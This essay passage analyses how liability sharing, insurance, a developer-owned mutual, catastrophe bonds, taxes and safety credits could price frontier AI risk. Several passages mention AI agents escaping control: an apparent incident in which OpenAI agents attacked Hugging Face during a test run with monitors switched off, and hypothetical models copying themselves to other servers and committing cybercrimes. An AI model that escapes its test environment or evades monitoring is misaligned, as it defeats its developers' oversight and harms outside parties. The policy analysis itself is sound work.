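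A developer might take more risks if its rivals covered part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Friedman therefore proposes that rivals pay only after the responsible firm can pay no more. The firm would then have as much to lose as it does today, and the remaining cost would fall on rivals, who could put pressure on it, instead of on victims, who can't. This is a good answer, but Friedman allows for exceptions. He thinks it might sometimes be better to save a failing developer, for instance if it is close to a breakthrough in safety. Rivals would then start paying sooner, and he suggests treating their payments as loans to the firm.

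It is less clear that rivals could monitor one another effectively. They would need to see how a competitor trains and tests its models, the information developers guard most closely, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. Friedman suggests that firms could agree on safety practices and hire outside auditors, with an antitrust exemption if necessary. Auditors could protect trade secrets, but a reckless developer might refuse to let them in. The law would have to let the other firms insist on an inspection, or they would be paying for a danger they could not control.

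The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big a developer is. A firm that doubled its spending on monitoring would owe the same share as before, and a small, careless firm would owe little. A better formula would have to include the quality of each firm's oversight, which is much harder to measure.

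Friedman recognizes that his plan depends on the underlying law. If courts rarely hold the first developer liable, there is no excess for the others to pay. The plan also depends on the other developers keeping their value after a catastrophe. If governments responded by shutting down frontier AI, the companies would lose much of their value just when victims needed them to pay.

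## Insuring AI developers: exclusions, specialist policies and a proposed mutual

Liability alone gives a developer little reason to prevent losses it could never pay for. Insurance might do better, because an insurer collects premiums before anything goes wrong and can charge careless customers more. Insurance could also compensate victims after a developer's own assets run out. But most insurers are now trying to avoid AI risks, and the largest developers can't buy nearly as much cover as they might need.

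### What insurers cover now

Most business policies predate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and don't mention it, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents they never priced, and they have begun to exclude them. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies. According to press reports in April, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's unproven allegation that AI was used could be enough to remove cover for the claim.

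Insurers with permission to exclude AI may not use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most of the affected businesses hadn't checked their cover.

CSIS also reproduces a chart of 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. This overstates the gap, because a business needs only one policy that covers a given risk, and a cyber policy, for example, isn't expected to cover physical injuries. Still, some of the 14 risks are not covered by any of the eight kinds of insurance.

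A few specialists sell the missing cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool after evaluating the tool, and Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer governs its AI before they offer a policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, ties insurance to its own standard for the security and reliability of AI agents. Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has raised $40 million on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so even the largest policy would cover only a quarter of that loss.

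Frontier developers face a much bigger shortfall. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance did not pay the full amount. Insurers are reluctant to offer more cover partly because thousands of businesses use the same few models. An insurer can cover 10,000 warehouses because they won't all burn down on the same day, but one fault in a popular model could produce 10,000 claims at once.

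In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warns investors that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Mercer, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also says that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Too big to be insured?*). Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warnings tend to be gloomy, but this one is consistent with the limits that insurers offer.

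The insurers' retreat restrains the businesses that use AI much more than the companies that build it. CSIS argues that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. That may be true of a small firm whose customers demand proof of insurance, but clearly not of OpenAI or Anthropic, which have grown quickly with little cover. Developers also pass risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays $20,000 a year could recover at most $20,000 from OpenAI if a faulty answer led to a million-dollar injury claim.

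### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

The hospital in the first section paid $50,000 a year for nurses to double-check an AI scheduling agent, which prevented $80,000 of expected losses. Full insurance would tempt it to stop. An insurer could leave part of every loss with the hospital, but the hospital would have to bear at least 62.5% of its losses before the double-check was worth paying for, and a policy that covers only 37.5% of a claim would be of little use. Inspection works better. If the insurer can confirm for $5,000 a year that the nurses are doing their checks, it can offer a discount of up to $75,000, which gives the hospital a reason to keep the double-check even with full cover.

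Insurers can also require customers to meet a safety standard, refuse to insure them, or reject claims from those who broke the policy's terms. Some also pay for safety research. Car insurers, for example, fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates vehicles on safety. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the ratings stay honest because the insurers who rely on them pay for the crashes.

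None of this shows that insurance makes firms more careful. The uninsured hospital was already doing the right thing, so the most a good insurer could do was avoid making matters worse. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, the most systematic treatment of the subject, Cristian Trout argues that insurance can reduce harm overall only if firms were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout now works for AIUC, but he did the research before he joined and without its funding.

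Inability to pay is the standard example of a distortion that insurance can correct. A start-up with $5 million in assets and a 1% yearly chance of doing $100 million of damage has an expected liability of only $50,000 a year, so it won't spend $300,000 on a safeguard that halves the risk. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 million, an accurate premium would be about $1 million, and the safeguard would cut that by $500,000. The insurance has to be compulsory because the start-up would not choose to pay $1 million to avoid an expected cost of $50,000.

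There is good evidence that requiring insurance works for ordinary pollution. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of an insurance requirement for oil and gas producers in Texas, which found that small firms' environmental record improved substantially and much of their production moved to larger firms with better records. Oil and gas accidents were frequent enough for insurers to price, which isn't yet true of AI catastrophes.

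### Where Trout expects insurance to work

Trout divides accidents by who suffers them and by how large and frequent they are. He sees little role for insurers when the victims are customers, who already put some pressure on the firm, or when accidents are small and frequent, because firms learn from those quickly. He sees the most potential in rare accidents that cost outsiders more than $100 million. His AI example is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did a much milder version of this to Hugging Face less than a year after he published the paper.

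He gives other reasons, besides insolvency, racing and the underfunding of shared safety research, why frontier developers may take too little care. A single bad accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each developer has reason to let the others pay to prevent one. Young companies also tend to neglect unlikely disasters, and the developer most willing to race is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

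An insurer that covers the whole industry could correct some of this. The monitoring technique from the first section would cost $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten developers. If the benefit came as fewer accidents, an insurer of all ten would save $10 million in claims, so it would fund the research. Ten insurers that each covered one developer would have the same problem as the developers, because each would save only $1 million.

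This is why Trout wants a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, owned by the firms it insures. He proposes a narrow legal mandate requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, leaving routine losses to the ordinary market. The mandate would also bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A developer that insures itself this way moves money between its own accounts, and nobody independent inspects the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

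Trout thinks the mandate would work best with liability that doesn't depend on proof of fault. Insurers would then have less to gain from arguing about blame and more from preventing accidents. The current American approach relies mostly on existing negligence law, which does not give insurers that incentive.

### Nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for Trout's proposal. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover reactors at a price utilities could afford. Operators must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide who pays for any remaining damage.

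Every nuclear operator may have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. The blogger aashishreddy credits this shared liability with helping to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators inspect one another. But the industry founded the institute in 1979, just after the Three Mile Island accident, which would have alarmed operators even if they had owed nothing for it.

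*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that insurers pricing nuclear risk in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that is one every four years compared with one every 200. The insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude, although they had very little data. The two estimates may differ partly because each side counted different events as serious incidents.

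Critical safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers much of the credit because they inspect plants, rate their safety and help accredit operators. However, a federal agency also licenses and inspects every reactor, so the record can't show what insurers would have achieved alone. Frontier AI has no such agency. The nuclear scheme is also too small to cover the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost well over $100 billion, several times the American limit.

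Insurers handled terrorism much less well. Before September 2001, most commercial policies covered it without a separate charge. After the attacks cost them $32.5 billion, insurers limited cover or stopped selling it, and major construction projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without it. In 2002 the US government agreed to pay part of any future catastrophic loss. Britain had created a similar scheme in 1993, after IRA bombings in London. These schemes made buildings insurable again, but they did less to encourage owners to take precautions, particularly in America, where the government charges no upfront premium for its share. Property owners also have little control over whether terrorists attack, whereas AI developers largely decide how they train and test their models.

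AI losses could easily go uninsured, as most pandemic losses did, if exclusions keep spreading and nobody sells catastrophe cover to replace what they remove. American insurers began adding virus exclusions to commercial property policies in 2006, after the SARS outbreak. When businesses closed in 2020, most had no cover for the lost income, and American courts mostly sided with the insurers. Trout puts the pandemic's cost to the United States at about $16 trillion, far more than any insurance market could have paid.

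### The sceptics' case from cyber insurance

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue, in a passage Trout quotes, that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks". They draw on the example of insurance against hacking, where the technology also changes quickly.

For years, cyber insurers relied on long annual questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. A company could promise good security, get its policy and then let its security weaken. CSIS observes that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. An insurer that inspects more strictly than its competitors can also lose business to them, so competition may drive down both prices and standards.

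The sceptics' most troubling evidence is that, after a breach, some insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might prove negligence in court. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. If an insurer can save $2 million in claims by spending either $200,000 on lawyers or $1.5 million on better security, it has a financial reason to choose the lawyers, even though only better security protects people from attacks.

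Trout accepts much of this criticism but says the market has improved. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on certain requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. The business is profitable, so prices must be roughly right overall, even if they are wrong for individual customers. He recommends disclosure laws and no-fault liability to reduce the incentive to hide evidence.

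Crude premiums also have some value, because they rise with a firm's activity. A developer whose premium doubles when it deploys twice as many agents has a reason to deploy fewer, even if the insurer can't tell how carefully the developer monitors them. But the premium gives the developer no reason to monitor each agent better.

The improvements in cyber insurance may not carry over to frontier developers. An insurer can scan a company's website from outside and see that its software is out of date, but it would need access to training and test records to see whether a developer has left its monitors off during a test, as OpenAI did in July. Developers have so far granted that access only on their own terms. If AI insurance took 20 years to mature, it would also come much too late.

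### The mutual proposed in September 2026

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani propose that frontier developers insure one another. All three work for AIUC, so they have a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance. They argue that lawsuits are slow and seldom lead to an expert investigation of what went wrong.

Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. The three proponents write in Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it encouraged building in brick and spread fire-prevention practices. Shipowners' mutuals now cover over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Many of the largest American law firms have also formed mutuals, although they compete fiercely for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

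In outline, the leading developers would jointly own an AI mutual, with no single member in control of the board. Each would pay a premium based on how risky its practices are and how much AI it develops and deploys. The mutual would set safety standards and fund shared research. When a member had an accident or a near miss, experts from the other members would review what went wrong. The mutual would charge more to members that ignored the standards, and it could reject their claims if they broke the terms of their policies.

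In a hypothetical mutual, five developers each insure against accidents of up to $20 billion and bear the first $1 billion themselves. If each has a 1-in-200 chance of such an accident every year, the fair premium is $95 million each, or $475 million in total. After ten years without a claim, the mutual would hold $4.75 billion, ignoring interest and expenses. A $20 billion accident would then leave it $14.25 billion short, so each member would have to contribute another $2.85 billion.

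That prospect would give each developer a strong reason to watch the others, as in nuclear power. But the mutual would also create moral hazard. The developer that caused the accident would pay $3.85 billion of the $20 billion instead of all of it. For a company rich enough to pay $20 billion itself, joining would reduce the direct penalty for carelessness by about four-fifths. The mutual would have to offset this by inspecting its members and basing their premiums on the findings. If it only collected premiums and paid claims, it would probably make its members less careful.

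The proposed mutual would solve the insolvency problem only if it covered losses larger than one member could pay, and five members can't spread such losses very far. Trout concedes that pooling is not very effective for rare catastrophes and expects the benefit to come from the insurer's motive to prevent them. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would add more layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal cover for the largest losses. But if the federal cover were free, it would subsidise the most dangerous risks.

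Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, which would help competitors agree on safety standards, but it does not protect boycotts. The mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily refuse a developer. A reckless developer could also leave and insure itself. Members might also prefer low premiums and lenient inspections, since they would all benefit from both until an accident happened.

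As a fallback, Trout proposes that the government require catastrophe cover and have insurers provide it through a joint company. He hopes this threat would persuade developers to form a mutual voluntarily. Friedman's shared liability plan, which makes surviving developers pay what a bankrupt one can't, would give them another reason to join. Without either kind of pressure, the developers that most need inspection would have less reason than others to volunteer for it.

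### Pricing a loss that has never happened

The premium in the example depends on the 1-in-200 estimate, which insurers can't base on past catastrophes because there haven't been any. They can instead break a possible disaster into steps and estimate how likely each one is. For example, a developer's agents might escape from a test once every five years. In half of those cases, the developer might fail to notice for a day, and in 1 in 20 of those unnoticed escapes, the agents might reach a system where they could do $20 billion of damage. Multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 by 0.05 gives 0.005, or 1 in 200.

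Evidence from tests and near misses can improve the estimates of the first two numbers. Trout notes that testing a live AI system is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to its limits. The Hugging Face attack is also limited evidence of how long an escape can go unnoticed. The last number is mostly guesswork. If the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, the fair premium could be anywhere from $9.5 million to $950 million.

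Monitoring that halved the chance of missing an escape would halve the premium whatever the last number was, so an insurer could confidently offer a 50% discount. But if the monitoring cost $30 million a year, the developer would buy it if its insurance premium were $95 million and refuse it if the premium were $9.5 million. An insurer can therefore offer the right discount on a premium that is too low for the savings to pay for the monitoring.

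Insurers already reason this way about terrorism. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would cost little, and large differences between insurers' answers would at least show where they need better evidence. It could not produce a meaningful premium for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

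### Paying to keep people able to take over

Insurance could also support oversight at the firms that use AI. Some evidence from medicine suggests that experienced staff lose skill when they rely on AI. After experienced endoscopists began using AI routinely, they found a precancerous growth in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from about 28% before (Budzyń et al., 2025). The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

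Keeping staff well practised costs money, and clients can't easily see which firms do it. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a firm that proves its staff's skill by promising to pay damages if it fails to catch an AI error. A firm with skilled staff expects to pay less often, so the promise costs it less. But the promise is credible only up to what the firm and its insurer can pay.

In an invented example, an AI makes a provable error in one job out of 1,000, and the firm checking its work promises to pay the client $1 million for any error it misses. Skilled staff catch 80% of these errors and unskilled staff catch 30%, so the promise costs a skilled firm an average of $200 per job and an unskilled firm $700. If clients will pay $400 extra for a guaranteed job, only skilled firms will offer the guarantee, so clients can trust it.

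Now suppose each firm has only $100,000, so an insurer must cover the other 90% of the promise. Assume also that the insurer breaks even, half of all firms are skilled, and any firm the insurer doesn't audit pays the average rate. The table shows the promise's expected cost per job.

| Chance that an audit reveals the firm's skill | Skilled firm | Unskilled firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $425 | $475 |
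| 50% | $313 | $588 |
| 100% | $200 | $700 |

Without audits, the guarantee costs both kinds of firm more than the $400 that clients will pay, so neither offers it. Because they share a premium, the skilled firm subsidises the unskilled one. If audits have a 50% chance of detection, only the skilled firm can afford the guarantee again, and it has a financial reason to keep its staff in practice.

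Bauer derives a general version of this result. A single guarantee can separate skilled firms from unskilled ones over a range of job values, and the greatest possible width of that range is proportional to

W + (1 + λ) × q × K

where W is the firm's own capital, K the insurer's capacity, λ the insurer's markup and q the chance that an audit reveals the firm's skill. If q is zero, the insurer's capital adds nothing to the range, however much there is. Larger AI policies from insurers that don't inspect their customers would therefore do nothing to help clients recognize skilled firms. This is theory, and Bauer has not tested it on real insurance contracts, but it gives a precise reason to care more about how insurers inspect than about how much cover they sell.

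If clients learn what the auditors found, for example because insurance terms appear in bids for contracts, they can recognize a skilled firm without the guarantee, so the firm has less reason to offer one. That is fine for the clients, but they don't pay the insurer for the information, so an insurer that counts only its own savings will audit less than would be best for everyone.

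## Pricing the risk before harm occurs: catastrophe bonds, taxes and subsidies

Insurers offer AI developers little catastrophe cover, partly because one accident could cost more than an insurer can afford to lose. Investors have far more money. In January 2026, Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil proposed that developers pay investors to take on some of the risk. Governments could also tax risky development or pay for safety work. Each approach requires someone to estimate a danger, or judge the value of a safeguard, before there has been a disaster to learn from.

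### How an AI catastrophe bond would work

Investors in a catastrophe bond lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers use these bonds mainly to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) adapts the idea to AI.

A developer would issue the bond through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold the money. Hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risk would buy it, and the vehicle would keep their money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If the defined catastrophe happened, the vehicle would release some or all of the money for payouts. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended. Payouts would not depend on the developer or an insurer staying solvent, because the vehicle would already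 hold the money.

Part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay a smaller surcharge. Reti and Weil expect the index to build on the work of evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk data and let in auditors.

Reti and Weil discuss three possible triggers for a catastrophe bond payout. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set threshold, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm done. Paying out once AI losses across the industry passed a set total would avoid disputes about which developer was to blame, but each developer would bear less of the cost of its own carelessness. They suggest combining the first two, so that a measured event moves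 the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it.

### What a safer developer would save

Investors ask for more than the expected loss because they dislike uncertainty. Reti and Weil calculate the coupon as the expected loss plus a multiple of that loss, which they estimate at 4 to 6 times for AI. A $500 million bond with a 1% yearly chance of a full payout has an expected loss of $5 million a year. The table shows what the developer would pay before and after a safety assessment that convinced investors the chance had halved.

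| Yearly chance of payout | Expected loss | Coupon at a multiple of 4 | Coupon at a multiple of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $25 million | $35 million |
| 0.5% | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $17.5 million |

At a multiple of 5, halving the risk cuts the coupon from $30 million to $15 million, so the developer would gain from any safeguard that does this for less than $15 million a year. Without a bond, if the developer expected to pay the $500 million itself, the same safeguard would save it only $2.5 million a year. The bond therefore makes the incentive six times as strong, but only if the coupon falls when the risk does. With a fixed coupon, the developer would pay the same however careless it became, and investors would bear the loss.

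The high price also gives developers a reason not to issue the bond. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can survive a $500 million loss, so it has little need to pay $30 million a year for cover that pays out $5 million on average. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence. Without such a requirement, the largest developers might not buy it.

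The bonds would be tiny compared with the losses people fear. Reti and Weil estimate that five leading developers paying about $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, warn that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output. A $500 million bond would cover 0.5% of the direct damage. The world's catastrophe bonds totaled $65.6 billion at the end of June, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026), and that money already backs other risks.

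The incentive is too small for the same reason. Halving a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, but the developer would gain only $15 million from the bond, so it would still refuse a safeguard that cost $20 million.

### Whether investors could price the risk

Loss of control is very hard to define as a payout trigger. A reader of AI Frontiers asked what it means for an AI system to control resources if the money is in a fund under the name of a person who does what the AI wants. In the Hugging Face attack, a trigger based on unauthorized access might have paid out hundreds of millions of dollars for an incident that did little damage, while a trigger based on damage would have paid nothing. If the payout went to the developer, a trigger based on access could even reward it for losing control of its agents. Requiring a court's finding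 would prevent that but delay the payout by years.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) likewise concludes that AI bonds lack a suitable measure to trigger payment, and that the payout could easily fail to match the actual loss. Investors have little experience with measured triggers even for natural disasters. Bonds with such triggers made up about 3% of the catastrophe bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, while 81% paid according to the issuer's own losses.

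Investors would also know much less than the developer about how dangerous its models are. Trout and colleagues argue that a bond therefore can't replace standards, underwriting and audits, because someone still has to assess the risk before selling it. The price alone can't replace that assessment, since a 7% coupon could mean either a 1% chance of disaster and a multiple of 6 or a 1.4% chance and a multiple of 4.

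Investors would have to rely on the index, which developers would have a strong incentive to manipulate. A developer could save its best monitoring for the systems it expected assessors to examine. An index based only on OpenAI's products, for instance, would have credited the company with safeguards that were missing from the test behind the Hugging Face attack.

Cyber insurance is the nearest precedent, and its bond market is thin. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reports that by September 7 no cyber bond had been issued in 2026 in the standard format that large investors can resell to each other. He attributes this to conditions in the wider insurance and reinsurance market. This explanation weakens Reti and Weil's argument that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors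 could also stay away because they found the trigger confusing or had simpler investments available.

Cyber investors also prefer narrow cover, typically bonds that pay only for a single, extreme event (Geneva Association, 2026). In July the investment manager Man Group said this structure should protect existing cyber bonds from the turbulence around Claude Mythos, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. But it would leave victims without a payout if AI helped criminals carry out thousands of separate attacks, each too small to trigger a bond.

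Investors will take on some man-made risk. Pool Re, which reinsures terrorism losses in Britain, raised $134.5 million with a bond in March, according to Artemis' *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). But *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests that a market in AI catastrophe bonds may emerge only after society-wide AI incidents. The bonds would then come too late to help prevent the first such incident.

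AI bonds have a further disadvantage for investors. A hurricane barely affects share prices, but an AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to crash just as the bond's investors lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this works only while markets still function. If the disaster killed everyone or destroyed the financial system, investors would lose everything whether or not they owned the bond, so they would not ask for a higher coupon to cover that risk. A developer with a 1% chance of a covered accident would therefore pay about the same $30 million whether its chance of causing human extinction was zero or 1%. Reti and Weil still expect the bonds to make extinction less likely, because the index would reward better safety practices in general. That is plausible only to the extent that the practices that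 prevent covered accidents also prevent extinction.

### Taxes on risky development

A tax could charge a developer for much larger losses than a bond could cover. The developer in the earlier liability example refused to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss. A tax equal to the expected harm would cost it $10 billion a year, which it could pay, so it would buy the safeguard instead. The tax would work even for a disaster that left nobody to sue.

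But the government would have to know the probability. If officials put it at 1 in 10,000, the tax would be $1 billion and the developer would again refuse the safeguard. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes surveying experts, including the developers, and using their answers to set compulsory fees for a government guarantee. The survey would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum to encourage honesty. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts chose "above 1 in 1,000" when the group had predicted 20%, that answer would earn a bonus.

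The method works best when respondents answer independently and care about the bonus. A few developers could agree to give low estimates, and a developer that might save $9 billion in fees would ignore any realistic bonus. The survey would need enough independent experts to outweigh the developers' estimates, and those experts would need access to the developers' evidence.

Governments could more easily tax computing power, as in Pinter's model, because they can count chips and electricity. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Monitoring uses computing power too, so a simple compute tax would charge developers extra for oversight. If the government exempted monitoring, developers would have a reason to label other work as monitoring. They could also avoid the tax by training their models abroad. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) opposes a compute tax mainly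 on the grounds that AI will create jobs. This is a reasonable reply to people who want the tax to protect workers, but it doesn't address the argument that developers impose risks on others.

### Tax relief for safety work

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel claim in *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, that AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that reclaims tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, so the United States would not fall behind China.

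That is politically attractive, but it limits what the credits can do. In the earlier example of two racing firms, cutting oversight was worth up to $22.5 billion to each. A credit that pays part of the cost of safety research would barely reduce the incentive to cut oversight, because the firm that did so would still win more often.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a more specific credit. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that it would be worth 25% of a company's investment in AI security research and responsible development. To qualify, the company would have to spend more than it did the previous year and publish its findings. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) adds that the company would also have to publish a safety policy and that the credit would expire after ten years.

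Tax officials would have to measure safety spending, and companies could inflate it. Suppose a company spent $100 million on safety last year and spends $101 million this year. If a 25% credit covers the full amount, the government pays the company $25.25 million for $1 million of additional research. If the credit covers only the increase, the company could spend $50 million one year and $150 million the next, and collect $25 million without doing any more research than if it had spent $100 million each year.

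Relabelling would be harder to stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight broad areas of qualifying research, including alignment, data privacy and governance. Training a model to follow instructions more closely is alignment research, but it also makes a better product, so the company would probably have done it anyway. An earlier draft of the proposal, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), acknowledges this "safety-washing" and relies on detailed documentation, industry benchmarks and the American tax authority's experience with research credits to address it. Requiring companies to publish their findings would also help, since other researchers could see what the government had paid for.

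A research credit could also fail to address the step where oversight breaks down. Before the Hugging Face attack, such a credit would have helped pay for OpenAI's monitors but given the company no incentive to switch them on for the test. A credit for running monitors would be better targeted, but officials would need evidence that a monitor worked and that someone responded to its alerts.

The consumer incentive is modeled on tax relief for energy-efficient appliances. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but nobody can yet measure how likely an AI agent is to attack strangers. Certifiers would probably measure reliability instead, which customers already have reasons to pay for. Taking back tax benefits after an accident targets harm more directly, but like large punitive damages, it could discourage developers from looking for incidents involving their own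 systems.

### Public payment for research and tools

Governments can avoid some of these problems by paying for research directly. If a government paid the $3 million for the monitoring technique in the first section and gave the technique away, the ten developers would gain $10 million, not counting any benefit to the public.

Someone must still decide which research to fund. Grants are usually awarded for a plan, so researchers can promise safety benefits for work they wanted to do anyway. A prize could instead reward a result, such as a monitor that catches 90% of the attacks testers have hidden in agents' records, with few false alarms. Contestants might build a monitor that recognised only the testers' attacks, so the organisers would have to keep the test cases secret and replace them often. Developers might also cut their own research budgets once the government started paying.

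Even an excellent free tool costs money to run. Governments could encourage its use by buying AI only from companies that can show their systems are safe. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* recommends this, along with tax credits. Such a purchasing policy would work best on developers that want large government contracts, and it would have the same weakness as the bond's index if the government checked only the systems it buys.

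### How much spending would be justified

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a country should spend on this work in total. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

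Jones, an economist at Stanford, assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and becomes less effective as it grows. If the country spends a share s of GDP every year for T years, the remaining chance of extinction is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(T × s)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

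With these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as today's population. He then ran 10 million simulations with a range of assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, mostly where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The abstract of his published chapter keeps the conclusion that at least 1% is justified in most cases.

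These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them, because the March 2025 version appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. By Jones's figures, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. If every year's cost counts, the main case justifies no spending, because even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. But the result is very sensitive to the size of the risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

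The case for a smaller programme is stronger, because it doesn't depend on guessing what a whole year's GDP could achieve. At $10 million a life, a ten-year, $30 billion programme would be worth its cost to 340 million Americans if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 1 in 110,000. Jones's formula implies a reduction of about 1 in 280,000 in the main case, so the programme would have to be roughly two and a half times as effective as he assumes. That seems quite possible given how little has gone into the work so far. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future.

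Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, and IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests a similar earmarked tax. Trout and colleagues put technology companies' projected AI infrastructure spending at about $400 billion a year. If companies didn't cut back in response, a 1% tax on that spending would raise $4 billion a year, enough for the $30 billion programme. Raising 1% of American GDP, or about $290 billion a year, would take a tax of more than 70%.

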